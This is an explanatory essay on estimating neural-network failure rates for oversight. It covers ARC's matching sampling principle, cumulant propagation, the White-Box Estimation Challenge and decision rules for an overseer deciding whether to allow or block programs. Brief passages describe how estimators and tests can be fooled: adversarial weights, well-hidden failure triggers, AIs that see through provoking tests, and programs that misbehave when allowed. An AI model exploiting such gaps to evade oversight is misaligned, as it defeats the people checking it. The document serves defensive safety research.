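Nobody has proved that every extraordinary coincidence has a short explanation, but for some neural networks, estimating the average output from the weights is already more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. These networks have random weights and do nothing useful. An overseer's question B is also about an average output, because if a final check turns a forbidden output into 1 and every other output into 0, the average is the failure rate.

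### What it means to match sampling

The Alignment Research Center gave a semi-formal statement of its matching sampling principle in 2025. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ. If you run it on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. Writing ε² for 1/N, the first version of the principle says that each network design has an estimator G, and each choice of weights has a short explanation π, such that for every ε

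time taken by G(θ, π, ε) ≤ constant × (time for one run) / ε²

(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M_θ(x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ(x),

and G is mechanistic. The first condition allows G about as much time as N runs would take, and the second requires it to be at least as accurate as those runs. "Short" means no longer than some constant multiple of the size of the network. The explanation is for an algorithm to use, so it may be as hard for a person to read as the weights themselves.

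This version fails because the explanation can contain the answer. For the 40-bit program, π could be the number K of bad inputs, which takes at most 41 bits. G would divide K by 2^40 and get the exact failure rate without using anything about how the program works.

The Center's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. G receives a randomly chosen c and has to estimate the average output over all x for that c. The time limit stays the same, and the error condition becomes

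average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance over x of M_θ(c, x)).

Suppose c is the first 20 bits of the program's 40-bit input. There are about a million failure rates, one for each value of c, and listing them could take 22 million bits. If the program's code is 100,000 bits long, an explanation of similar length is too short to contain the list, so G has to work out most of the rates from how the program operates.

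The Center still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the principle can't do without the word, because random sampling trivially matches random sampling.

Some of the Center's researchers spent about six months on a conjecture that might have supplied a formal substitute. It concerned the sum of a method's squared errors with a budget of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For random sampling, this sum is the variance times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum finite, which requires it to beat sampling by slightly more than a logarithmic factor. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

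Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof checker Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how often an estimator looks up parts of the problem, and it makes the main version very likely false. Another weakness of the substitute is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run a network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often beat random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as random sampling. Hilton and colleagues also found estimators with a finite total squared error for some particular problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

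Matching the accuracy of sampling is of little use for rare failures. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion and the overseer has enough computing power for a million runs. The variance is then about 10^-9 and ε² is 10^-6, so the principle allows a squared error of 10^-15. An estimator that always returned zero would easily meet this bound, with a squared error of only 10^-18. The Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Nobody has yet built such an estimator, and the evidence so far comes mostly from networks with no structure beyond their layers.

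### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each hidden layer has n neurons, where n is the network's width. A layer multiplies its n inputs by an n × n matrix of weights to get a total z for each neuron. It then applies an activation function to each total, usually the ReLU function max(z, 0), and passes the results on. A final matrix after the last hidden layer produces the outputs.

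Every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs, given the weights of one particular network.

Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It starts with a summary of the distribution of the inputs and calculates from the weights how each layer changes that summary. The summary is a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, so that for two quantities X and Y

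average of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

A third-order cumulant is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for. For a normal distribution, every cumulant of third order or higher is zero, so these terms measure how far the neurons' values depart from that distribution. The method applies the presumption of independence by tracking cumulants up to some order K and ignoring nearly everything above it.

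Multiplying by a weight matrix causes no difficulty. A neuron's total is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so its mean is the same weighted sum of their means, and the covariance of two totals is

Cov(z_i, z_j) = sum over all a and b of W_ia × W_jb × Cov(x_a, x_b).

Third-order cumulants follow the same rule, with three weights in each term. The rule gives correct output cumulants if the input cumulants are correct.

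The activation function introduces the approximation. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its first two neurons have the totals z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each value has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and the covariance is 0.180. A second-layer neuron that subtracts the second value from the first has the total y = max(z₁, 0) − max(z₂, 0), with mean 0.

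If y were normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of max(y, 0) would be σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. So a method that assumes y is normal with mean zero needs only the variance of y to estimate this average.

| Method | Variance of y | Average of max(y, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first two neurons as unrelated | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Include their covariance | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| True value | 0.322 | 0.178 |

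Including the covariance removes about two-thirds of the error. The rest arises because y isn't normally distributed. In particular, y is exactly zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. Higher-order cumulants can correct for this. The corrections are smaller in a wide network, because each total is a sum of hundreds of values and its distribution is therefore much closer to normal.

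To get the covariance of 0.180, the method uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. For two totals with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance r, the covariance after ReLU is

r/4 + r²/(4π) + r⁴/(48π) + …

With r = 0.6, the first three terms are 0.150, 0.029 and 0.001. In a random network of width 256, r is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons. The second term is then about 2% of the first, so the method can stop early.

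But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, and in that case r = 1. The first term alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.341, however wide the network was. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms that repeat a neuron, by also expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up (for K = 1, the sum of all the variances). When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the network grew wider.

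### A gain equal to the width, and what depth does to it

The number of cumulants grows quickly with K. At width 256, the table of covariances has 65,536 entries, the third-order table has 16.8 million and the fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. But from the third order upwards, the largest table can be rebuilt from smaller tables that together have n times fewer entries. A "factorised" version of the algorithm uses these smaller tables and gives the same answer about n times faster.

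That saving is the source of the main theoretical result. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each. Wu and colleagues proved that

time for sampling ∝ n²/ε², while time for factorised cumulant propagation ∝ n/ε²,

so the gain over sampling is proportional to the width. The proof treats the number of layers as fixed, lets the width grow, and requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU isn't, though they expect the result to extend to other functions.

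They tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To get the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the factorised versions to reach the same squared error. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the methods started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

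Mechanistic estimates become less accurate with depth because small errors at one activation step feed into the next. A sampled run has no such errors at any depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the squared error of the mechanistic estimate, relative to the variance of one run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. The constant depends on K, so raising K can increase the error in a narrow or deep network. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

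The gains in arithmetic also have not yet shortened the running time. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which computers do very quickly, but a small share of other operations takes up most of the running time. The researchers think better programming would fix this.

A more serious limitation for an overseer is that the theorem bounds only the average error over random weights and gives no bound for any one network. Somebody who knew the method could choose weights that broke its assumptions. Trained weights also have structure that random ones lack. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder.

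### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center became interested in average outputs because it wanted to estimate the probability of rare, disastrous ones. Its first experimental paper on the subject was Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*. In a setting the Center describes as simple, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, ranks all possible next word-pieces. The paper estimates how often a particular one comes first when the input is random.

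Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method for estimating the probability of a rare output, using small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that tend to produce the output, runs them more often, and gives each result less weight to compensate. If a type of input makes up a thousandth of normal use but half of the test, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to numbers the model computes internally and estimates the probability from its tail. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding suitable inputs, so it is weakest against a failure whose trigger someone has hidden well.

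In the 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues returned to the problem with cumulant propagation. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's total is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with 5,695 sampling runs, which took a similar amount of computation.

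With 5,695 runs, sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the true probability is below 1 in 5,695. If an event is 100 times rarer, with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, there is a 99% chance that it never occurs in the sample and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error of under 30% at such probabilities. It remained better than every other method in the test until the probabilities were about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times below the 1-in-5,695 limit.

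The method can do this without observing the event because it estimates the shape of the distribution for a neuron's total and calculates how much of that distribution lies above 3. RoMA, the sampling tool that Levy and Perl recommend, also uses the tail of a curve, but it gets the curve from sampled runs. Cumulant propagation derives the curve from the weights and includes its skew.

Tail probabilities are very sensitive to small errors in the distribution's shape, so 30% is a respectable figure. A normal total with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.70 exceeds 3 about 9 times in a million. Raising the standard deviation by 3%, to 0.72, increases that to about 15 times in a million, or by about 70%.

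An error of 30% would hardly matter for the 40-bit program, because an overseer mostly needs to tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. But the test used 205 random networks, where the rare event is the far end of a smooth distribution. A program that opens the valve on one particular 40-bit string is different, because its outputs on all other strings can look ordinary, with none close to opening the valve.

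Such an estimate could also be useful during training. Ordinary training uses only sampled inputs, so a dangerous event that never occurs in the sample has no influence on the network. A cumulant estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer could adjust them to lower the estimated probability of the event without ever observing it. As a first trial, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that this may be because the method is reliable only for random networks, and a network soon stops being random as it is trained.

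### A contest open to both kinds of method

In 2026 the Center and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants submitted programs that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average value of each neuron in its last layer over standard normal inputs. The programs could use sampling, cumulants or both.

The organisers set the compute budget in FLOPs, so faster hardware gave no advantage. They scored each entry by its squared error, lowering this score as a reward for using less than the full budget. If a program went over budget on a network, the grader replaced its estimates for that network with zeros.

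The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that a highly intelligent AI may not fall for tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so running it many times may not be a reliable check. The contest's organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling altogether.

The networks changed from round to round. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists the network sizes and computing budgets for the first two rounds. Each budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

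| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget per network (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

In Phase 1, the best-performing methods tended to be based on variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks when they wrote this, so it describes the general pattern and not a final ranking.

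The successful variations were probably very different from plain random sampling, but the published descriptions aren't enough to establish what most of them were. *A technique census of Phase 1* warns that these descriptions are a heavily selected sample. It cites an entrant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

One entrant, skibidi toilet (2026), published a method in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*. The contest's networks add no constants to their neurons' totals, so doubling an input exactly doubles the output. The average output therefore equals the average input length, which is known to be 15.98 at width 256, times the average output over inputs of length 1. The method only has to sample directions, and it uses 66,048 from a construction in coding theory instead of random ones. These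 are spread evenly enough to give the exact average of any polynomial of degree five or less, so the only error comes from finer variation in the network's output.

The same method corrects the early layers with exact formulas. For example, the average output of a first-layer neuron is the length of its weight vector divided by √(2π), the same formula as for the average of max(y, 0). The method also uses a trial batch of 1,344 directions to find neurons that are rarely active, leaves them out of the main calculation, and adds a correction for them.

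This method uses a lot of knowledge about the network's structure. It still counts as sampling under the Center's working rule, because its final estimate relies on the assumption that the untried directions resemble the tried ones.

The method in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) combines sampling and analytic calculation more evenly. It runs evenly spread inputs through the first 31 layers, then calculates the last layer's averages from a formula, adjusting for skew. It also pulls the sampled figures towards an analytic estimate and applies a correction learned beforehand from other networks.

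The Phase 1 result is limited evidence against the Center's expectation. The Center's prediction concerned the best possible algorithm, and entrants had about six weeks to find one. Networks with 32 layers of width 256 also suit cumulants poorly, since their accuracy had already suffered at eight layers. The contest also scored average outputs, which sampling handles much better than rare failures. Even if a method spreads its roughly 66,000 directions well, it will usually miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion.

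The Center's researchers discussed the problem of depth with entrants during the contest. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) records their view that cumulant methods would probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run. Adding higher orders improves the estimate at first, but the series eventually diverges. They thought this divergence mattered more for very narrow networks, with a width of around 16, than for those in the contest. In deep networks, more and more of the variation lies along a few directions, and their most promising idea was a method that would track those directions closely and use little computation on the rest.

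For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with the stated aim of making cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of layers to width fell to 1/64, the same as in the four-hidden-layer networks where Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. A win for cumulants in Phase 2 would therefore support the theory in the conditions it was designed for, but it wouldn't reverse the result for the narrower, deeper networks of Phase 1.

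*Everything we tried* (504aldo) describes a cumulant method built for Phase 2. The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget on networks of this size, so most of the work went into reducing the computation. Each ReLU layer makes the values less like a bell curve in its own way, and later weight matrices carry this effect forward. The method stores a separate set of matrices for each layer's effect instead of one table with a billion entries.

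The method calculates only the two parts of that table that the next ReLU step uses: the skew of each neuron and a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of third-order terms that involve one neuron twice and another once. It also compresses older effects. Once an effect has passed through more than four layers, the method describes it using 384 directions instead of 1,024, and later only 224. Reducing either number further made the estimates much worse.

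Tracking the fourth-order terms in full would have taken too much computation, but 504aldo found that the most useful ones were nearly proportional to the covariances. The method replaces them with the covariances multiplied by one number per layer, which 504aldo fitted to the results for eight sample networks. This roughly halved the squared error. Nobody has explained why the proportionality holds. Anthropic's model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

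The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside separate prizes for mechanistic ideas and say the center is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. 504aldo's method falls between the two. It runs no inputs through the network it evaluates, but a few of its constants come from measurements on other networks, and the method works only if the new network resembles those.

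## Deciding whether to allow, block or keep computing

When deciding whether to run a program, the overseer has to consider the program's estimated failure rate, how much harm a failure would do, and what the overseer gives up by blocking a program that would have behaved well.

Call a program bad if it would give a forbidden output while in use, and let p be the overseer's credence that a program is bad. If the overseer allows the program, its expected loss is p × harm. If it blocks the program, it loses the program's usefulness for certain. So it should allow the program when

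p × harm < cost of blocking.

Suppose a forbidden output does 1,000 units of harm and blocking the program does 10. The overseer should then allow the program only if p, its credence that the program will produce a forbidden output, is below 10/1,000, or 1%. If p is 0.03, the expected harm is 30 units from allowing the program and 10 from blocking it, so the overseer should block it.

A program that can fail isn't necessarily bad in this sense. Suppose the overseer knows that the 40-bit program has exactly one bad input. Over a million uses with random inputs, the program has about a one in 1.1 million chance of receiving that input, and the expected loss is about 0.0009. The overseer should therefore allow the program, even though the answer to question A is yes. If an attacker knew the bad input and could send it, the expected loss would be close to 1,000.

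The more often people will use the program, the more testing it needs. For the chance of a failure to stay below 1% over a million random inputs, the failure rate has to be below about one in 100 million, which allows 11,000 bad inputs. A million clean test runs give an upper limit of 3 in a million, which is 300 times too high. An overseer that relied on this method would need about 300 clean runs for every planned use.

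### What a check is worth

Suppose the overseer starts with a credence of 0.03 that a program is bad. At a loss of 2, it can run a check that flags 80% of bad programs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| Result | Probability | Credence afterwards | Better decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 92.75% | 0.65% | Allow | 6.5 |
| Flagged | 7.25% | 33% | Block | 10 |

The average loss is about 6.7, or 8.7 including the loss from running the check. Blocking immediately would mean a loss of 10, so the check is worth running.

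At a credence of 6%, the same check is worthless because the overseer would block the program whatever the result. Even a clear result would lower the credence only to 1.3%, which is still above the 1% threshold for blocking.

For any credence p, the expected loss from running the check and acting on the result is

2 + 200p + 8p + 0.5(1 − p) = 2.5 + 207.5p.

The expected loss from checking a program before deciding is the sum of the loss from running the check, the harm from bad programs it misses, the loss from blocking bad programs and the loss from blocking good ones. If p is the probability that the program is bad, this total is lower than the expected loss from either allowing the program at once (1,000p) or blocking it at once (10) when p is between 0.32% and 3.6%.

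The overseer therefore only needs to know whether its credence is below 0.32%, above 3.6%, or in between. A credence of one in a million could be too low by a factor of a thousand without changing the decision. Small errors near a boundary don't matter much either, because the two options have almost the same expected loss there.

Large errors do more harm when the credence is too low than when it is too high. If the right credence is 0.02 and the overseer uses 0.05, it blocks the program and loses 10 instead of an expected 6.65. If the right credence is 0.05 and it uses 0.002, it allows the program, and its expected loss is 50 instead of 10.

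Calibration is hard to confirm for credences this low. Suppose an overseer assigns a credence of 0.3% that each of 300 programs is bad, and later learns that none of them was. By the rule of three, it can then be 95% confident that less than about 1% of such programs are bad. But if 0.3% are bad, a group of 300 has only a 41% chance of containing none, so the overseer will probably need a longer record to reach that bound.

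If the harm were a million instead of 1,000, the threshold for allowing a program would fall to 0.001%. A clear result divides the odds that a program is bad by 0.95/0.2, or about 5, so one such check can reverse a decision to block only if the credence that the program is bad is less than about five times the threshold. For very harmful failures, the overseer needs checks that miss far fewer bad programs.

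### Answers that improve with time

Many calculations have no fixed running time, because the overseer can stop them early or let them run longer. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can pause and resume with almost no overhead, gives some answer whenever it is stopped, and gives better answers with more time. Their example is a robot that classifies objects on a conveyor belt. It first sees each object as it comes out from behind a partition and must react before the object reaches the end of the belt. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the robot has much more time for some than for others.

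A performance profile shows how good an algorithm's answer is likely to be after each amount of computing time. Dean and Boddy describe several shapes. With a one-shot profile, the answer is useless until the algorithm finishes. A loop over all 2^40 inputs has this profile if the overseer will accept only a proof that the program never fails. Random testing has diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 clean runs lowers the upper limit on the failure rate by 0.0015, while adding 1,000 clean runs to a million lowers it by only 0.000000003.

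An overseer with several programs to judge has to divide its time among them. If all the profiles have diminishing returns, it should give each slice of time to the program that will gain most from it. Deadlines complicate this, so Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last one. Suppose the overseer has to decide about program X in one hour and program Y in two. Only Y can use the second hour, so the overseer first assigns that hour to Y. It then gives the first hour to whichever program would gain more, given that Y already has an hour. If it had started with the first hour, it might have given Y both hours and X nothing.

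Some methods need to know their time limit in advance. For example, cumulant propagation must fix the highest order it will track before it starts. An overseer can make such a method interruptible by running it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. If the overseer has to stop just before the 8-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the best answer comes from the 4-second run. The latest finished run has always used more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

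### When to stop

If the overseer can choose how long to compute, it should stop when the gain from another moment no longer exceeds its cost. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work this out for an answer whose value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), when each second costs c. The best time to stop is

t = ln(k/c)/k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, this is 9.2 seconds. Doubling c shortens it to 2.2 seconds, and if c is greater than k, it's best not to start.

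Random testing can follow the same curve. Suppose the overseer's 3% credence is that the program fails on one input in a thousand and will almost certainly fail in use. Otherwise, it never fails. A faulty program passes n random runs with a probability of about e^(−n/1,000). If each run costs 0.001 and the overseer allows the program only after n clean runs, its expected loss is

30e^(−n/1,000) + 0.3(1 − e^(−n/1,000)) + 0.001n.

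This is lowest after about 3,400 runs, when it is 4.7. (The formula ignores the small saving from stopping at the first failure.)

The result depends heavily on what the overseer thinks a fault would look like. If the 3% were instead a credence that the program has one bad input out of 2^40 and that an attacker knows which one, the profile would be almost flat. A million clean runs would leave the credence at practically 3%, so the overseer should block the program without testing it.

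An overseer often combines several methods, for example by proving part of the input space safe and then sampling the rest. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problem of controlling systems built from several anytime algorithms. Suppose each minute of proof search halves w, the fraction of inputs not yet proved safe. After n clean runs on those inputs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3w/n. Horvitz and Breese analyse how to divide time between preparing a problem and solving it. Here their formula gives a sampling time of 1/ln 2, or about 1.4 minutes, however long the overseer has. With an hour available, the overseer should search for proofs for 58.6 minutes and sample for the rest. If the search gets stuck early, the overseer should start sampling straight away.

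### Valuing one more calculation

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus a penalty for running it. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the best choice as the computation with the highest value, and a reasoner should stop when none has a positive value.

This value is much easier to calculate if we assume that the next computation is the last. Russell and Wefald made that assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* to choose search steps in the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. But they also showed that the assumption fails in general.

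Looking only one step ahead fails in the testing example. One clean run lowers the credence only from 3% to 2.997%, so the overseer blocks the program whether the run is clean or fails. A single run therefore has no value, and an overseer that looked only one step ahead would never start testing. Yet 3,400 runs lower its expected loss from 10 to 4.7. The credence first drops below 1% after about 1,100 clean runs. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports the same problem in game-playing programs, where one sample often isn't worth the computation it takes, although several together are.

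Running two checks can also be useful when running only one is not. Suppose the overseer starts with a credence of 6% and has two checks, each with the accuracy and loss given earlier, whose mistakes are unrelated. It runs the second check only if the first is clear, and allows the program only if both are clear. Two clear results lower its credence to 0.28%. The expected loss of the whole procedure, including the checks, is 7.7, compared with 10 for blocking at once.

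Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat a whole series of computations as a single decision problem. At each point, the reasoner can stop or perform one of the available computations, and the value of a computation includes everything the reasoner might usefully do afterwards. They proved that the best policy computes whenever the one-step rule does, so the one-step rule can stop too soon but never continue too long. With an unlimited supply of unrelated checks at 2 each, the overseer should start checking at any credence up to about 22%, while under the one-step rule it would block above 3.6%.

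Hay and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much computation is worthwhile. On average, the number of computations the best policy performs is at most the value of knowing the truth divided by the loss each computation adds. At a credence of 0.03, knowing the truth would lower the expected loss from 10 to 0.3, so it is worth 9.7. The best policy therefore uses fewer than five checks on average, or fewer than 9,700 test runs that each add 0.001 to the loss.

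They prove a stricter limit for choosing between an option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, when every success rate is equally likely at first. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the known option λ, and each computation subtracts c from the payoff, the best policy never performs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 computations. Suppose that, for one use of the 40-bit program, blocking is worth 0.99 and each run subtracts a millionth. The overseer should then stop after at most about 9,900 runs, even if it has enough computing power for a million.

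Other problems have no such maximum. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the unknown success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the best policy is to keep testing until successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of runs has a 4/9 chance of cancelling out (the paper gives 1/3), so testing can last arbitrarily long, although very long tests are unlikely.

### Budgets, prices and proofs

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, distinguishes three versions of the problem. A reasoner may have a fixed budget and want the lowest expected loss, pay a price for each computation, or need a proof before it can stop. For the 40-bit program, these correspond to a limit of a million runs, a charge of 0.001 for each run, and a requirement to prove that K = 0. When computation has a price, the lowest achievable loss V after a record of results h satisfies

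V(h) = min{R(h), min over c of [cost of c + average of V(h with the result of c added)]},

where R(h) is the expected loss from stopping and making the best decision, and c is any available computation. Solving this equation exactly is generally as difficult as solving the original problem.

Tuisov proves that choosing the most informative computation can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose one computation would reveal which of two equally likely log formats a program uses, and another would reveal whether the program is bad. If the credence that it is bad is 0.03, the first computation provides 1 bit of information and the second only 0.19 bits, but knowing the log format would prevent no harm.

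A computation that provides very little information can't be worth much, though. Tuisov shows that its value, ignoring later computations, is at most L√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss and I is the information measured with natural logarithms. For the check at a credence of 0.03, this limit is about 160, which is far too high to help the overseer, since the check lowers the expected loss by only 3.3 before accounting for the resources it uses.

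Tuisov also proves that a computation can't have a negative value, leaving aside the computing power it uses, because the reasoner can ignore the result. The proof assumes that the reasoner's present credence equals the average of the credences it might have afterwards. A reasoner with limited computing power may violate this condition, and logical inductors satisfy it only in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects to theories that treat the results of unfinished computations as ordinary probabilities, because a reasoner needs computation to obey the laws of probability. Further computation may make an overseer's decision worse, for example if a developer chooses which proofs the overseer sees.

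### The cost of choosing what to compute

Savage's worry that accounting for the effort of thinking might lead to paradox applies here too. Choosing the best computation also takes computation, and so does deciding how long to spend on that choice. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that following this reasoning through leads to an infinite regress.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, add that choosing which computations to run is often harder than solving the original problem. A chess program that works out the right move is of little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. A program that first searches for the best way to use its thinking time may use up that time on the search.

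Their solution is to look for a bounded-optimal program, meaning the best program for a given machine and range of tasks, instead of the best computation in each case. A designer can do the difficult work once, before any cases arrive. The limits of 0.32% and 3.6% are a small example, since the overseer can calculate them once and then needs only two comparisons for each program it checks. The limits hold only while the harm, the costs and the accuracy of the check stay the same.

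Horvitz and Breese end the regress similarly. Their formula for the stopping time always takes the same small amount of computation, so they add that amount to the total as a constant. In their numerical example, the constant is a hundredth of a second.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning (2018)* describes finding the best series of computations as intractable, but notes that some thought about what to compute can be better than either none or a full analysis. Simple rules of this kind have worked well in practice, though Russell and Subramanian caution that there is no reason to suppose they are optimal.

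### Stopping rules measured in language models

An overseer that uses a language model to judge programs can use more computation by letting the model reason for longer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small model to behave like an anytime algorithm. They interrupted its reasoning after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, made it give its best answer each time, and rewarded correct answers. On mathematics benchmarks, it did better at every token limit than a model trained with a common method that rewards only the final answer.

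Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured how much a little more reasoning helps. They had two models work on mathematics problems, pausing them every 256 tokens to ask for an answer. They then compared each answer with those given after four separate continuations of 256 tokens each.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
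|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.9% | 1.9% |

If these rates apply to every problem, further reasoning would lower the chance that a Qwen answer is right whenever that chance is already above 95%. For the DeepSeek model, the threshold would be about 91%. A computation could therefore have negative value even without counting the computing power it uses. This is impossible for the ideal reasoner in Tuisov's proof.

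A stopping rule has to work when nobody knows whether the current answer is right. Chu and colleagues tested rules that used signals such as the model's confidence and how long its answer had stayed the same. They scored each rule by its accuracy averaged over a range of computing budgets. A rule that predicted only whether the current answer was wrong scored about 1.8% higher on Qwen and 1.6% higher on DeepSeek than giving every problem equal turns. Trying to predict whether more reasoning would correct the answer added little, and the best of the more detailed rules gained another 0.7% on DeepSeek and nothing clear on Qwen.

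A useful signal can also take more computing than it saves. One rule compared the answers from four parallel attempts at the same problem. When Chu and colleagues counted the extra attempts against the rule without changing its choices, its score on DeepSeek fell from 0.819 to 0.672.

They also measured how much is lost by looking only one step ahead. They compared a rule that knew exactly how much the next block of reasoning would help with a schedule that used the same kind of hindsight to plan several blocks ahead. On small groups of problems with Qwen, the one-step rule scored 0.820 and the longer plan 0.902. No real overseer has such hindsight, but the gap shows that better predictions of the next step wouldn't be enough. All these figures come from mathematics problems with known answers, and the rates could be very different for judgements about whether a program is safe.

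### Judging decisions instead of credences

The rules so far turn a credence into a decision. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the decisions directly in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. In each round, an agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will receive, between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The theory has two requirements:

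- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than its actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the total of rewards minus promises in those tests falls without limit.

Suppose a safe run is worth 1, a harmful run 0 and blocking 0.99. An overseer blocks every program and estimates 0.99 each time. One hypothesis recommends allowing the programs that pass a quick test and promises 0.995 for each. The overseer has to try this, and if 99.8% of those programs behave well, the runs average 0.998, which is more than the hypothesis promised. The overseer can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, so it must raise its estimate for these programs to at least 0.995 and make choices that earn that much, but it never has to state a probability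 that a program is harmful.

The theory also better handles the program that reads the overseer's credence and misbehaves on every run the overseer allows. The hypothesis "always block this program" predicts a reward of 0.99, and blocking always yields that reward. The overseer's average reward must therefore be at least 0.99 in the long run. Since allowing the program yields no reward, the overseer must block it in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

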